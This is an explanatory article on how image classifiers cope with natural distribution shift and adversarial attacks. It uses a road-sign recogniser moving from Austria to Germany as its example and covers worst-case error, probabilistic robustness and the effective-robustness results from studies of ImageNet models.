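# Robustness of AI systems to natural distribution shift and adversarial attack, and assurance across the development pipeline

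## What does it mean for an AI system to be robust?

An AI system is robust if it keeps behaving acceptably when its inputs or surroundings change. These changes may be unplanned, such as worse light or a new camera, or chosen by an attacker to make the system fail. *Beyond generalization* (Freiesleben and Grote, 2023) gives an example of each. A model that matched certified ophthalmologists at grading eye photographs for diabetic damage could not grade many of the photographs that clinics in Thailand took in poor light. A coloured patch placed in the scene was enough to make the motion-tracking system of self-driving cars fail. For Freiesleben and Grote, the common problem is that models do very well under test conditions and then often fail in use.

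Most controlled research on robustness uses image classifiers, and the field's vocabulary is also easiest to learn from them. For example, a company might train a road-sign recogniser on Austrian roads and then sell it in Germany.

### Learning from examples

A classifier is a program that takes an input *x*, here a small camera image of a road sign, and returns an answer *y* from a fixed list, here the rule the sign imposes, such as no overtaking, no lorries with trailers, or a speed limit of 50. It learns what each sign looks like from thousands of images that the company collects and people label with the right answer. The classifier contains many adjustable values, called parameters. For each batch of images, training software runs the classifier, uses a loss function to score how bad its answers are, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the average loss.

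A low average loss on the training images proves little, since a large model can memorise them. Developers therefore split their data at random into three parts, as Freiesleben and Grote describe: training data for fitting the parameters, validation data for choosing between settings and designs, and test data that they keep out of training. These parts must be strictly separate. In *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving*, Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) assembled more than a million sign images from around the world, including altered copies (e.g. rotated, brightened or blurred), and kept each original in the same part as its copies so that the model was not tested on near-duplicates of its training images. A model's clean accuracy is the share of ordinary, unaltered test images that it gets right.

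A random split draws the training and test images from the same collection, so the test score estimates how well the model will do on further images from that collection. Statisticians treat the collection as a sample from a *distribution*, a full description of which inputs and answers occur together and how often. The score is a good forecast if the data in use come from the same distribution, but it provides no evidence of whether they do. According to Freiesleben and Grote, developers mostly defend the assumption that the distributions match with their knowledge of the field, because a proper statistical check takes vast amounts of data.

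*Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a company that trained a roadside detector for self-driving cars using images from a game engine. The detector did very well on test images from the same engine but failed badly in a real car. The engine had drawn every roadside with the same simple texture, and the detector had learned to recognize that texture. The texture was a *spurious feature*, one that is associated with the right answer in the training data but does not determine it. Testing on more images from the engine would not have revealed the problem.

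### Three kinds of distribution shift

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data, P, and the distribution of the data it receives in use, Q. Without some assumption about how P and Q relate, no guarantee about performance on Q is possible. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives an example in which photographs of cats and dogs stay the same, but every cat is now labeled a dog and every dog a cat. The photographs alone don't reveal the change, and the model is now wrong wherever it used to be right. Theoretical work therefore starts by restricting how Q may differ from P, and three restrictions are standard.

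In *covariate shift*, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes, but the probability of an answer given an input, P(y|x), does not. The recogniser encounters covariate shift when German signs show a familiar prohibition in an unfamiliar design. Such differences are common. *TSCLIP* (2024), a project on sign recognition across ten countries and regions, gives examples of no-overtaking, no-parking, no-pedestrians and stop signs whose designs vary by location.

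In *label shift*, the frequency of each answer, P(y), changes, while the distribution of inputs for each answer, P(x|y), stays the same. Suppose the Austrian images came mostly from Alpine roads with many warnings of falling rocks, and the German customers drive mostly in flat cities with many cyclist crossings. Each type of sign looks the same as before, but a model that learned to guess "falling rocks" whenever it saw a blurred triangle will now be wrong more often.

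*Concept shift* is a change in P(y|x), the relation between input and answer. For example, some road signs show no number and simply put a national default speed limit into force. The default depends on the country, so the same image can require different answers on the two sides of a border. Even a recogniser with perfect vision needs location data to give the right answer. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which governs speed-limit assistants in cars, requires a system that depends on knowing the country either to detect it or to let the driver set it.

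The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Under covariate shift, developers can weight each training image by how much likelier it is under Q than under P, for which they need only unlabelled German images. This fails for a pictogram that never occurs in Austria, because no training image contains it. Under label shift, they can estimate the new mix of signs from the model's predictions if they know which signs it tends to confuse and no new kinds have appeared. After a sudden concept shift, they generally have to collect new labels and retrain, but small regular updates can keep up with a gradual one. A real move into a new country usually involves some of all three shifts.

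Maletzky, Thumfart and Wruß (2021), in *Comparing the Machine Readability of Traffic Sign Pictograms in Austria and Germany*, isolated the effect of pictogram design. They inserted Austrian and German pictograms for 24 types of sign into the same photographs and added the same noise, blur or rain, so the image sets differed only in the pictograms. Networks trained on the current Austrian designs classified 98.9% of the Austrian test images correctly, but only 83.9% of the German ones. A few types of sign caused much of the loss. Networks trained on the German designs and tested on the Austrian ones had an average accuracy of 82.0%, but their accuracy on the sign for lorries with trailers was 1.1%.

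These figures probably overstate what a driver would notice, because commercial systems usually train on signs from many countries, as Maletzky and colleagues acknowledge. They also deliberately made the images hard. Still, the experiment cleanly measures how much an unfamiliar drawing alone can reduce performance.

### Three ways to count errors

Let *f* be the model and let ℓ be the loss, in the simplest case 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The average error on the training distribution is then

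$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\,\ell(f(x),\,y)\,]$$

The formula gives the model's average score over all possible random draws of an image and its right answer from P (𝔼 stands for the average). Developers can't make every draw, so they estimate this average from the test images. For the Austrian networks on Austrian signs, the estimate is about 1.1%.

The average error on a new distribution has the same form, with Q in place of P:

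$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\,[\,\ell(f(x),\,y)\,]$$

For the same networks on German signs the estimate is about 16.1%.

An attacker calls for a different kind of sum. Let A(x) be the set of altered versions of *x* that the attacker may choose from, for instance every image that results from putting one small sticker on the sign. The average worst-case error is

$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,\Big[\max_{x'\in A(x)} \ell(f(x'),\,y)\Big]$$

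The worst-case error is the average, over all images, of the largest error that any allowed alteration causes. The model counts as correct on a sign only if it gives the right answer under every allowed alteration. As defined in *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021), this differs from ordinary error only in taking the maximum over a set of alterations fixed in advance. One minus the worst-case error is the model's *robust accuracy*.

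Suppose a recogniser classifies 99 of 100 untouched signs correctly, but a sticker in some position would cause an error on 40 of those 99. Its ordinary error is 1% and its worst-case error is 41%, even if a sticker in a random position would hardly ever cause an error. Worst-case error cannot be lower than ordinary error on P if leaving the sign unchanged is an allowed option. Error on Q can be lower than error on P, for example if Q comes from a country with large, clean signs.

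Li, Liu and colleagues, in *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models*, bring natural shift and adversarial attack under one heading by treating texts that an attacker has altered as a sample from another shifted distribution. However, this distribution can depend on the model under attack, whereas German road signs look the same whichever model is used to recognise them.

### Pipeline, model and system

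The company's work follows a *development pipeline*. It first sets requirements, which specify the signs and countries to cover and the mistakes that matter most. It then collects and prepares the data, including the labelling and the three-way split. Next it trains the model, adapts it to the particular task, tests it, deploys it in cars, and updates it for as long as the product is in use. Freiesleben and Grote divide the sequence into four broader stages (defining the task, data, training and selection, deployment) and point out that choices at each of the first three can change how well the model performs after deployment.

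Adaptation is a separate stage because few developers train a model from scratch. A typical image classifier has two parts. The *feature extractor* turns the pixels into a list of numbers, the features. The *head*, which is much smaller, turns those features into an answer. A linear head scores each type of sign with a weighted sum of the features and picks the type with the highest score. In several of the models that Zhao and colleagues compared, the extractor was ResNet-50, a standard image network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of general photographs. The researchers attached a linear head with 454 outputs, one for each category of sign, and trained both parts further on road signs. This further training of a pretrained model is called *fine-tuning*.

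The model a developer starts from can greatly affect accuracy on images from a new region, though the effect varies by region. When Zhao and colleagues kept the Polish dataset and all other images from its region out of fine-tuning, a ResNet-50 recognised 84.6% of Polish signs, while CLIP, which was pretrained on images paired with text, recognised 97.2%. When they held out Germany in the same way, ResNet-50 scored 94.9% and CLIP 94.3%. The models also differ in size and design, so pretraining alone may not explain the Polish gap.

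The model, including both extractor and head, is one component of a larger *system*. The system also includes the camera, the software that finds a sign and crops the image, perhaps an electronic map, the rules that turn a recognised sign into a speed limit, the display, and the driver. It can fail even when the model is faultless, for example if dirt covers the lens or the country setting is wrong, and it can succeed with a poor model if the map supplies the limit that the camera misread. European law sets requirements for the whole system. The European Commission requires a warning light when something obscures the sensor for more than a moment, and a question mark beside any limit that the system assumes. The manufacturer must ensure that the system determines speed limits reliably for at least 14 years after the car is built.

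### What a robustness claim has to state

The claim "this recogniser is robust" is too vague to test. *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing* (Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues, 2026) lists four parts of a usable claim: the object, the behaviour, the condition and the acceptance criterion. Freiesleben and Grote, working from the philosophy of science, similarly ask what should stay stable, against changes in what, over what range, and within what tolerance.

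The acceptance criterion needs the most care. *Robust Computer Vision in an Ever-Changing World* (2023) defines robustness as consistency between training and test results, and accepts that a model which does very badly on both is therefore robust. This definition isolates the effect of the change, but it is useless to a buyer, because a recogniser that misreads half of all signs in Austria and half of all signs in Germany would pass. Freiesleben and Grote also measure stability, but they assume a model that performs well under training conditions. The simplest fix is to state a minimum level of performance under the new conditions.

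The European rules on speed-limit assistants do this by requiring the system to show the correct limit over at least 90% of the total test distance, and over at least 80% of the distance on each of urban roads, non-urban roads and motorways. The test is normally a 400 km drive on public roads, with at least 15% of it in darkness. Because each road type has its own minimum, a system can't pass by doing very well on motorways and poorly in towns. The 1.1% figure for the lorry-and-trailer sign is a reason to set a minimum for each type of sign as well when testing a recogniser.

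A complete claim for the company's product could then read as follows, with invented thresholds:

> Version 4 of the recognition model, with the country set to Germany and given cropped images from the car's front camera (object), names the rule each sign imposes (behaviour). It does so on German public roads, by day and night, for signs that are undamaged, uncovered and not hidden by fog, heavy rain or snow (condition). It is right for at least 97% of all signs and at least 90% of signs of each type (acceptance criterion).

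The Austrian networks, at 83.9% on German pictograms, would have fallen well short of this. Version 5 would need its own evidence, as would version 4 with a different camera. The word "undamaged" also narrows the claim, much as the European rules exempt signs with significant damage, including damage from vandalism. Evidence for the claim therefore bears on average error on Q but not on worst-case error. If the company is worried about people putting stickers on signs, it needs a second claim that specifies the allowed alterations A(x) and sets a minimum robust accuracy.

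## How do adversarial examples differ from naturally occurring changes?

An unfamiliar German sign design and a vandal's sticker on an Austrian sign can both make the recogniser fail. In *Out-of-Distribution Data*, Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) count both as distribution shift, as Li and colleagues do, but distinguish adversarial examples by malicious intent. They note that researchers have mostly studied the two problems separately. The attacker's intent affects how developers can measure errors and what they can do about them.

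### Selection, adaptation and size

An *adversarial example* is an input that somebody has deliberately chosen or altered to make a particular model get it wrong. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) use a similar definition in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* and point out that what matters is who supplied the input, which need not be special in itself. A stop sign lying on the ground is an ordinary hazard if the wind blew it over and an attack if somebody knocked it over to confuse self-driving cars, even though a camera would record the same image.

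Natural shift does not depend on the model, whereas an attacker can search for inputs that a particular model gets wrong. Average error is therefore a suitable measure for natural shift, and worst-case error for attacks. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) draws the same contrast between crafted changes and random noise, which is statistically independent of the model. It reports that most networks withstand random noise of very large variance, but that a tiny crafted change can alter the network's answer for virtually any correctly classified image.

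Developers could treat natural shift as an attack by training the model for the worst distribution within some distance of P. The guarantee would then cover every shift up to that distance. However, *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (2026) notes that real shifts often don't run in the worst-case direction. When they don't, training for the worst case can reduce performance on the shifts that do occur.

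Unlike natural changes such as the weather, attackers can also respond to a defence. Spammers, for example, change their messages when a filter improves. Gilmer and colleagues argue that much depends on who moves first. If spammers must commit to one way of misspelling suspicious words, their messages form an ordinary distribution, which the defender can sample and train on. If the defender must publish the filter first and spammers can study it, there is no fixed distribution to sample. Researchers have broken many published methods for detecting adversarial examples by tailoring new attacks to the detector.

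The size of the change is a less reliable difference. Much research on attacks assumes that the attacker makes only a small change, or *perturbation*, to an existing image. An image is a list of *n* numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel, and a perturbation δ adds something to each of them. Two common measures of its size are

$$\|\delta\|_2=\sqrt{\delta_1^2+\dots+\delta_n^2}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty=\max_i|\delta_i|$$

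Two measures of the size of a perturbation δ are the L2 norm, which is its ordinary length as a vector, and the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number. The attacker may use any perturbation whose size is at most some limit ε. By these measures, adversarial examples usually lie much closer to the original image than a photograph from another country would. But real attackers rarely have to keep their changes small. Gilmer and colleagues describe a pirate who streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises copyrighted video. The pirate can crop the picture or film a television screen, because viewers will put up with obvious changes as long as they can follow the fight.

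One advantage of a size limit is that researchers can specify exactly which changes they allow, which nobody can do for all the ways a German street might look. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) stress that natural variations have no precise definition, because nobody created them artificially. Developers can only collect samples. But many real attacks are just as hard to specify. An attacker may accept any change to a video that leaves the fight watchable, and a size limit is a poor substitute for that condition. For example, shifting an image by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but for most images it is a large perturbation by either measure.

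### What a rare fault costs

Suppose one ordinary sign in 10,000 triggers a fault in the recogniser. A million ordinary signs will produce about 100 errors, and the company may reasonably decide that other problems are more urgent. An attacker who has found a triggering sign and can show it to cars again causes an error every time. If the attacker's signs made up only 1% of the million, they would cause 10,000 errors, while the other 990,000 signs would cause about 99.

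The fault's rarity does not protect it for long. An attacker with access to a copy of the model can simply try ordinary images until one fails. The chance of at least one failure in *N* independent tries is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^N$$

This is 63% after 10,000 tries and 95% after 30,000. At ten tries a second, 30,000 tries take 50 minutes.

Gilmer and colleagues use the term *test set attack* for submitting ordinary, unaltered inputs in the hope of an error. Any model with a nonzero error rate is vulnerable to it, including models hardened against small perturbations. Some hardened models are easier targets than an unprotected model because they make more errors on ordinary inputs. Gilmer and colleagues also cite an artificial dataset on which an attacker who could make small changes to inputs could reliably find errors, even when the model failed on fewer than one ordinary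 input in 100 million.

How much a developer should give up for protection depends on how often attackers turn up. If they supply a share *p* of the inputs, the overall error rate is

$$(1-p)\times\text{error on ordinary inputs}+p\times\text{error on attacked inputs}$$

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the paper who disagreed with parts of it, argued in it that developers should estimate this mixture for their own product. Attackers are usually present some of the time, but not always. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a defended image classifier was preferable to an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. That figure applies to one type of attack and weights all errors equally. A forged speed limit that causes a crash does more harm than a misread parking sign, so a company could justify the defence even if attackers were present much less often.

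### Borderline cases

*Synthetic corruptions* are changes, such as added noise, blur or simulated fog, that researchers apply to existing images by a fixed recipe. Taori and colleagues group them with adversarial perturbations, because both involve modifying an image, and reserve the word "natural" for unmodified images. That grouping is useful for asking whether laboratory tests predict performance on real data. For questions about attackers, corruptions belong with natural shift, because the recipe is the same for every model, nobody searches for the noise pattern that does the most damage, and the usual score is an average.

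*ImageNet-A* is harder to classify as natural or adversarial. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, downloaded real photographs of objects from 200 of ImageNet's categories and ran them through two versions of ResNet-50. They deleted every photograph that either version recognised in any of ten crops, or for which either gave the right answer a confidence above 15%. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained. A further filter, which limited how often the same confusion could occur, left 1,452, and the researchers picked 80 of those by hand for being clear and showing only one kind of object. They estimated that people identify about 90% of the final 7,500 images correctly. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the filtering, identified about 2% correctly.

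The photographs in ImageNet-A are unaltered, but they are adversarial examples for ResNet-50 because researchers chose ones it misclassified. They are a fixed set of unusually hard natural images for any other model. Taori and colleagues' tests of 204 models support this interpretation. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet images scored close to chance on ImageNet-A, while among the better models each additional percentage point on ImageNet was associated with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. They concluded that filtering images against one model does not necessarily make them hard for later ones. An attacker with access to a newer model would have filtered again to find images that it misclassified.

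The term "natural adversarial example" can mislead. Karunanayake and colleagues apply it to a fatal 2016 crash in Florida in which, by their account, a Tesla's vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky. In the terms used here, the crash involved a natural shift, because nobody had painted the trailer to deceive the car.

A model can also be scored on its worst case among natural images, such as neighbouring frames of a video. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, took one frame from each of 1,109 videos, together with up to ten frames before it and ten after, about 0.3 seconds in each direction. Four human experts removed neighbouring frames that looked noticeably different. A model counted as correct on a video only if it was right on every remaining frame. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet recognised 67.5% of the original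 frames but only 52.5% of the videos under this stricter rule.

As Shankar and colleagues point out, this score uses the same formula as robust accuracy, with the neighbouring frames as the set of allowed alterations. An earlier study had found a loss of only about 3%, mainly because its measure was less strict. Both results can be correct. If each of 20 neighbouring frames independently had a 1% chance of turning a right answer into a wrong one, 18% of the videos would contain at least one such error. Real frames are not independent, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how much the measured loss depends on the way errors are counted.

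The video frames count as natural examples, since a camera recorded them without regard to the model. The worst-case score is still the right measure for a car that brakes based on a single frame, because the car will process every frame, including the worst. For a system that takes a vote over 20 frames, the average score matters more.

Misleading text is the clearest case where intent determines whether an input is a natural shift or an attack. Gilmer and colleagues mention that shops sell T-shirts with speed-limit signs printed on them. A pedestrian who wears one as a joke creates a natural shift for a car's sign recogniser, while someone who wears it to slow down passing cars is attacking the recogniser. The attacker needs no knowledge of the model's parameters, and the change is large and obvious. The company can estimate how often people wear such shirts by collecting street photographs,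 but that estimate doesn't limit how often an attacker will wear one.

### The argument that the two are one phenomenon

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* that a model can withstand heavy random noise but fail under a tiny crafted change without having any strange defect. On their account, such failures should be expected in any model that makes even a few errors on noisy images.

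The argument is simplest for a linear classifier with two possible answers. Its *decision boundary*, where one answer gives way to the other, is a flat plane (in as many dimensions as the image has numbers). Take an image that the classifier gets right, at distance *d* from the plane, and add random noise *z*. Each of the *n* numbers receives an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The answer becomes wrong if the noise carries the image across the plane, and for this only the part of the noise that points straight at the plane matters. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ. If Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below *t*, the error rate μ under noise is

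$$\mu=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Suppose an image has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers, and 1% of its noisy copies fail at σ = 0.1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the nearest error is about 0.23 away from the image. The typical length of the noise is σ√n, or about 39. The nearest error is therefore about 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy, even though 99% of those copies do not fail.

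The number of dimensions explains the difference. The noise is spread over 150,528 directions, so only a length of about 0.1 points at the plane, while an attacker puts the entire change into that one direction. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 0.23 changes them by a root mean square of about 0.0006, far less than a person could see. For the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset, with 3,072 numbers each, the typical noise length is 5.54 and the nearest error is only about 24 times closer.

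Removing the nearby errors would require a much lower error rate under noise. Moving the nearest error from a distance of 0.23 to 0.5 would require the linear classifier's error rate at the same noise level to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 3.5 million.

All this is exact for linear models. For other models, part of it follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If any classifier fails on a share μ of the noisy copies of an image, with μ below one half, then at least half of the noisy copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, a flat boundary keeps the typical noisy copy as far from an error as possible. The theorem concerns only noisy copies, so it does not rule out a network that fails on 1% of them but has no errors close to the clean image.

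Ford and colleagues measured how close errors lie to clean images for several networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies, then used an attack to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to the error they found was close to the linear prediction. At one noise level, for instance, a network misread 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" error is at a distance of 0.246, and the attack found one at 0.189. An attack free to aim for any wrong answer found a much closer error, at 0.024.

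There were exceptions among adversarially trained networks, which are trained on attacked images. For one such network on CIFAR-10, the nearest errors the attack could find were somewhat farther away than predicted. Another, trained on handwritten digits, had become more robust to small perturbations without improving at all under noise. The attack may also miss errors closer than the nearest one it finds.

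The experiments make a good case that small adversarial perturbations and errors under random noise have a common cause in ordinary image networks. This is a narrower claim than saying that attacks and natural shift are the same phenomenon. Gaussian noise is a synthetic corruption, and a new country's road signs do not look like noisy copies of the old ones. Ford and colleagues also found a more complicated relationship for other corruptions. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) reports that training against one kind of change sometimes helps with the other and sometimes involves a trade-off.

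The argument also leaves out the attacker's behaviour. The formula gives the distance to the nearest error, but not how hard that error is to find or what an attacker will try once the developer has repaired it. Goodfellow's objection in the paper by Gilmer and colleagues applies here too. An error rate under noise measures how much of the surrounding space consists of errors, but attackers care more about whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared by many models. The fast gradient sign method, a simple attack, calculates one altered version of each image. That version is a single point with no volume, so random noise would practically never hit it, yet most undefended models are very likely to misclassify it.

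### Do small perturbations say much about security?

In August 2019 the online journal *Distill* published a debate about a paper on the cause of adversarial examples. The paper argued that models learn patterns that really help to predict the right answer but that people cannot perceive, and that attackers exploit these patterns. A critical comment replied that this was a special case of models relying on superficial patterns in their data, which was already familiar from research on distribution shift. It cited models that reached 50% accuracy on ImageNet using photographs filtered until they looked plain grey to people. The comment also argued that robustness to small perturbations is mostly unrelated to security and real-world robustness, and that improving it can reduce other kinds of robustness. In experiments by Ford and colleagues, for example, adversarial training reduced accuracy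 on images with severely altered contrast from 85.7% to 55.3%.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) agreed with the commenters that perturbations below a size limit are a very small part of what models should withstand. But their paper had been about the difference between the patterns that models use and those that people use, and tiny perturbations are a good tool for exposing that difference. The two sides therefore disagreed less about security than the tone of the criticism suggests.

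The evidence on security mostly supports the critics. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product whose attackers would need to make changes that no human could detect, and as of July 2018 they had not found a compelling example. They also tested the best defence at the time for handwritten digit recognition, which had withstood every attack within its size limit. The defended model failed every time they altered only the background and left the digit clearly legible. Drawing a random line across the image also made it fail, after a median of six tries.

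Tests with small perturbations are still informative when a model fails them. An attacker who can make larger changes can also make all the smaller ones, so robust accuracy cannot rise as the set of allowed changes grows. A recogniser that fails under invisible changes is therefore also vulnerable to an attacker who can make any change. Passing is much weaker evidence of robustness, because the test covers no changes above the size limit.

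### Between the average and the worst case

For many products neither extreme is quite the right measure. A camera on a moving car will meet countless small variations in light and sensor noise, and the company may accept a few failures among them without accepting many. *Probabilistic robustness* is the probability that a model keeps giving the right answer *y* when an input *x* undergoes a random change δ:

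$$\mathrm{PR}(x)=\Pr_{\delta}\,[\,f(x+\delta)=y\,]$$

Developers have to choose the distribution of δ, such as a uniform distribution over changes up to some maximum size. They can then average PR over the test images, or set a tolerance ρ and count the images for which PR is at least 1 − ρ. As ρ shrinks, this criterion approaches the worst-case standard. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents training for this goal as a middle ground between ordinary training, which gives accurate but brittle models, and worst-case training, which is often too conservative.

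*PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured the probabilistic and adversarial robustness of 229 models on seven image datasets. The table shows results for two versions of a small network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10. The random changes in the table are evenly distributed up to the stated size, on a scale where colour values run from 0 to 1. AutoAttack is a standard combination of strong attacks.

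| Measure | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 94.85% | 83.83% |
| Average PR, changes up to 0.03 | 97.64% | 99.63% |
| Average PR, changes up to 0.12 | 47.07% | 94.85% |
| Accuracy under AutoAttack | 0.0% | 46.34% |

The ordinary model would pass many tests that use small random changes, but AutoAttack succeeds against it on every image. Its probabilistic robustness is almost no help in detecting this weakness.

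Comparing the columns takes some care, because Zhang and colleagues calculate PR only for images that the model classifies correctly before the change. Multiplying PR by clean accuracy gives the share of all images that the model classifies correctly both before and after a random change. For changes up to 0.03, this share is 92.6% for the ordinary model and 83.5% for the adversarially trained one, so a buyer who expects only mild noise is better off with the ordinary model. For changes up to 0.12, the adversarially trained model does better, at 79.5% against 44.6%.

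The result also depends on the type of noise. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the evenly distributed changes with noise from a Laplace distribution, the ordinary model's average PR at 0.12 fell from 47% to 30%. A developer who knows what kind of noise the camera produces can choose a distribution to match, but an attacker need not draw changes from any distribution. With a tolerance of 1%, an image still counts as robust if one random change in 100 causes an error. An attacker who can keep resubmitting the image with random changes needs about 100 tries on average to find one that causes an error.

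## How well do models cope with natural shift?

To learn how its recogniser will do in Germany, the company needs labelled photographs of German signs, because held-back Austrian photographs won't show this. Researchers who study natural shift likewise run a model on a standard test set, which comes from the same source as its training data, and then on a second set of unmodified images collected differently. Both sets use the same list of labels, so the two accuracies are comparable. For image classifiers, the standard set usually comes from ImageNet, and two widely used second sets are ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

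### Two new test sets for ImageNet

ImageNetV2 is an attempt to recreate ImageNet's original test set. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site that had supplied many of ImageNet's pictures. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, including paying crowd workers to check whether each photograph showed the object in question. The new set has 10,000 images, ten for each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Ordinary ImageNet models all do worse on it than on the original, although a model that has learned the categories might be expected to do equally well on both.

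ObjectNet introduces distribution shift deliberately. Its creators paid people to photograph household objects at home and told them how to turn each object, where to hold the camera and which room to use. The pictures therefore include chairs lying on their sides and other arrangements that people seldom photograph unprompted. Only 113 of ObjectNet's categories overlap with ImageNet's, so Taori and colleagues calculated standard accuracy for comparison on those categories alone.

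A low score on a new test set could also come from wrong labels, or from photographs that nobody could identify. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on ImageNetV2 and the original ImageNet. One critic found questionable labels in ObjectNet, but accuracy still dropped substantially after he accounted for them.

### Effective and relative robustness

Ranking models by their accuracy under shift can mislead, as Taori and colleagues show with two hypothetical models. One falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the shifted one, and the other falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is one point ahead under shift, but only because it is more accurate in general. It copes worse with the shift, losing 14 points while the first loses 5.

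The size of the drop can also mislead, because it depends on the model's original accuracy. Suppose a shift multiplies every ordinary model's odds of a right answer by 0.55. A model with 80% accuracy has odds of 4 to 1, which fall to 2.2 to 1, or about 69% accuracy. At 90% accuracy, odds of 9 to 1 fall to 4.95 to 1, or about 83%. The weaker model drops 11 percentage points and the stronger one 7, although the shift changed the odds of both by the same factor.

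Taori and colleagues get around this by comparing each model with ordinary models of the same standard accuracy. Let acc₁ be a model's accuracy on the standard test and acc₂ its accuracy under shift. The baseline β(x) is the accuracy under shift that one would expect from an ordinary model whose standard accuracy is x. The *effective robustness* of a model *f* is whatever it achieves beyond that:

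$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

The baseline comes from data. Taori and colleagues took 78 models that developers had trained on ImageNet without any special technique for robustness, and plotted each model's two accuracies against each other. They rescaled both axes from accuracies to the logarithm of the odds, which spreads out the values near 0% and 100%, and fitted a straight line through the points:

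$$\log\frac{\beta(x)}{1-\beta(x)}=a\,\log\frac{x}{1-x}+b$$

If the slope *a* is 1, the shift multiplies every model's odds by the same factor, as in the example above. Using that example's invented factor of 55% as the baseline, the model that fell from 80% to 75% has an effective robustness of about +6 points, and the one that fell from 90% to 76% has about −7.

A technique can raise effective robustness and still make a model worse. Suppose a developer starts with an ordinary model that scores 90% and 83%, applies some technique, and ends up with 80% and 75%. Effective robustness has risen from 0 to 6 points, but the model now gets 8 points fewer right under shift. Taori and colleagues therefore add a second measure, *relative robustness*, which compares the altered model *f′* directly with the model *f* that it came from:

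$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

A useful technique should score above zero on both measures. Researchers can use them to find out whether a technique works, but neither replaces a minimum level of accuracy. A buyer who cares only about performance in Germany should still prefer a recogniser that gets 76% there to one that gets 75%.

### What 204 image classifiers did in 2020

Taori and colleagues tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions, which produced about a billion predictions. The models included 78 standard ones, 86 that used a technique meant to improve robustness, such as adversarial training or unusual alterations to the training images, and 30 trained on much more data than ImageNet's usual training set. Seven of the shifts they tested were natural and the rest were synthetic. A model's performance on the synthetic shifts predicted its robustness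 to the natural ones weakly at best.

On ImageNetV2 the standard models lay almost exactly on the fitted line (r² = 1.00 to two decimal places), so a model's standard accuracy closely predicted its accuracy on the new photographs. The fit was nearly as close on ObjectNet (r² = 0.95). It was looser (r² = 0.83) on a set of YouTube video frames whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

Most of the robustness techniques did not improve accuracy on the natural shifts beyond what standard accuracy would predict. Developers had often supported such techniques by showing higher accuracy on a harder test set, but in many cases the new model was simply more accurate overall. Similarly, as network designs advanced from AlexNet, from 2012, to the much newer EfficientNet, accuracy under shift rose by about as much as standard accuracy would predict.

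The main exception was training on more data, but the gains were small. Among the models more accurate than a ResNet-50, one trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had an effective robustness of 2.1 points, and several trained on a billion Instagram images had 1.5. Another model, trained on 300 million images from a Google collection, was slightly below the line, at −0.23. None of these models came close to recovering the accuracy lost to the shift.

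Effective and relative robustness gave conflicting results for adversarially trained models on the worst-frame video test of Shankar and colleagues. These models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, so their answers changed less from frame to frame than expected. But among the ResNet-50 versions, the average relative robustness was −8.5 points. Adversarial training had reduced accuracy on the original frames so much that the steadier models still got fewer videos right than the ordinary ones.

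These results describe image classifiers from 2020. CLIP, released in 2021, lost far less accuracy on such tests than its ImageNet accuracy would have predicted. The 2026 road-sign experiments by Zhao and colleagues suggest that current practice still leaves large gaps in some places and hardly any in others. The ResNet-50 was far behind CLIP on Polish signs but about level with it on German ones, so testing only in Germany would have hidden the difference between the models.

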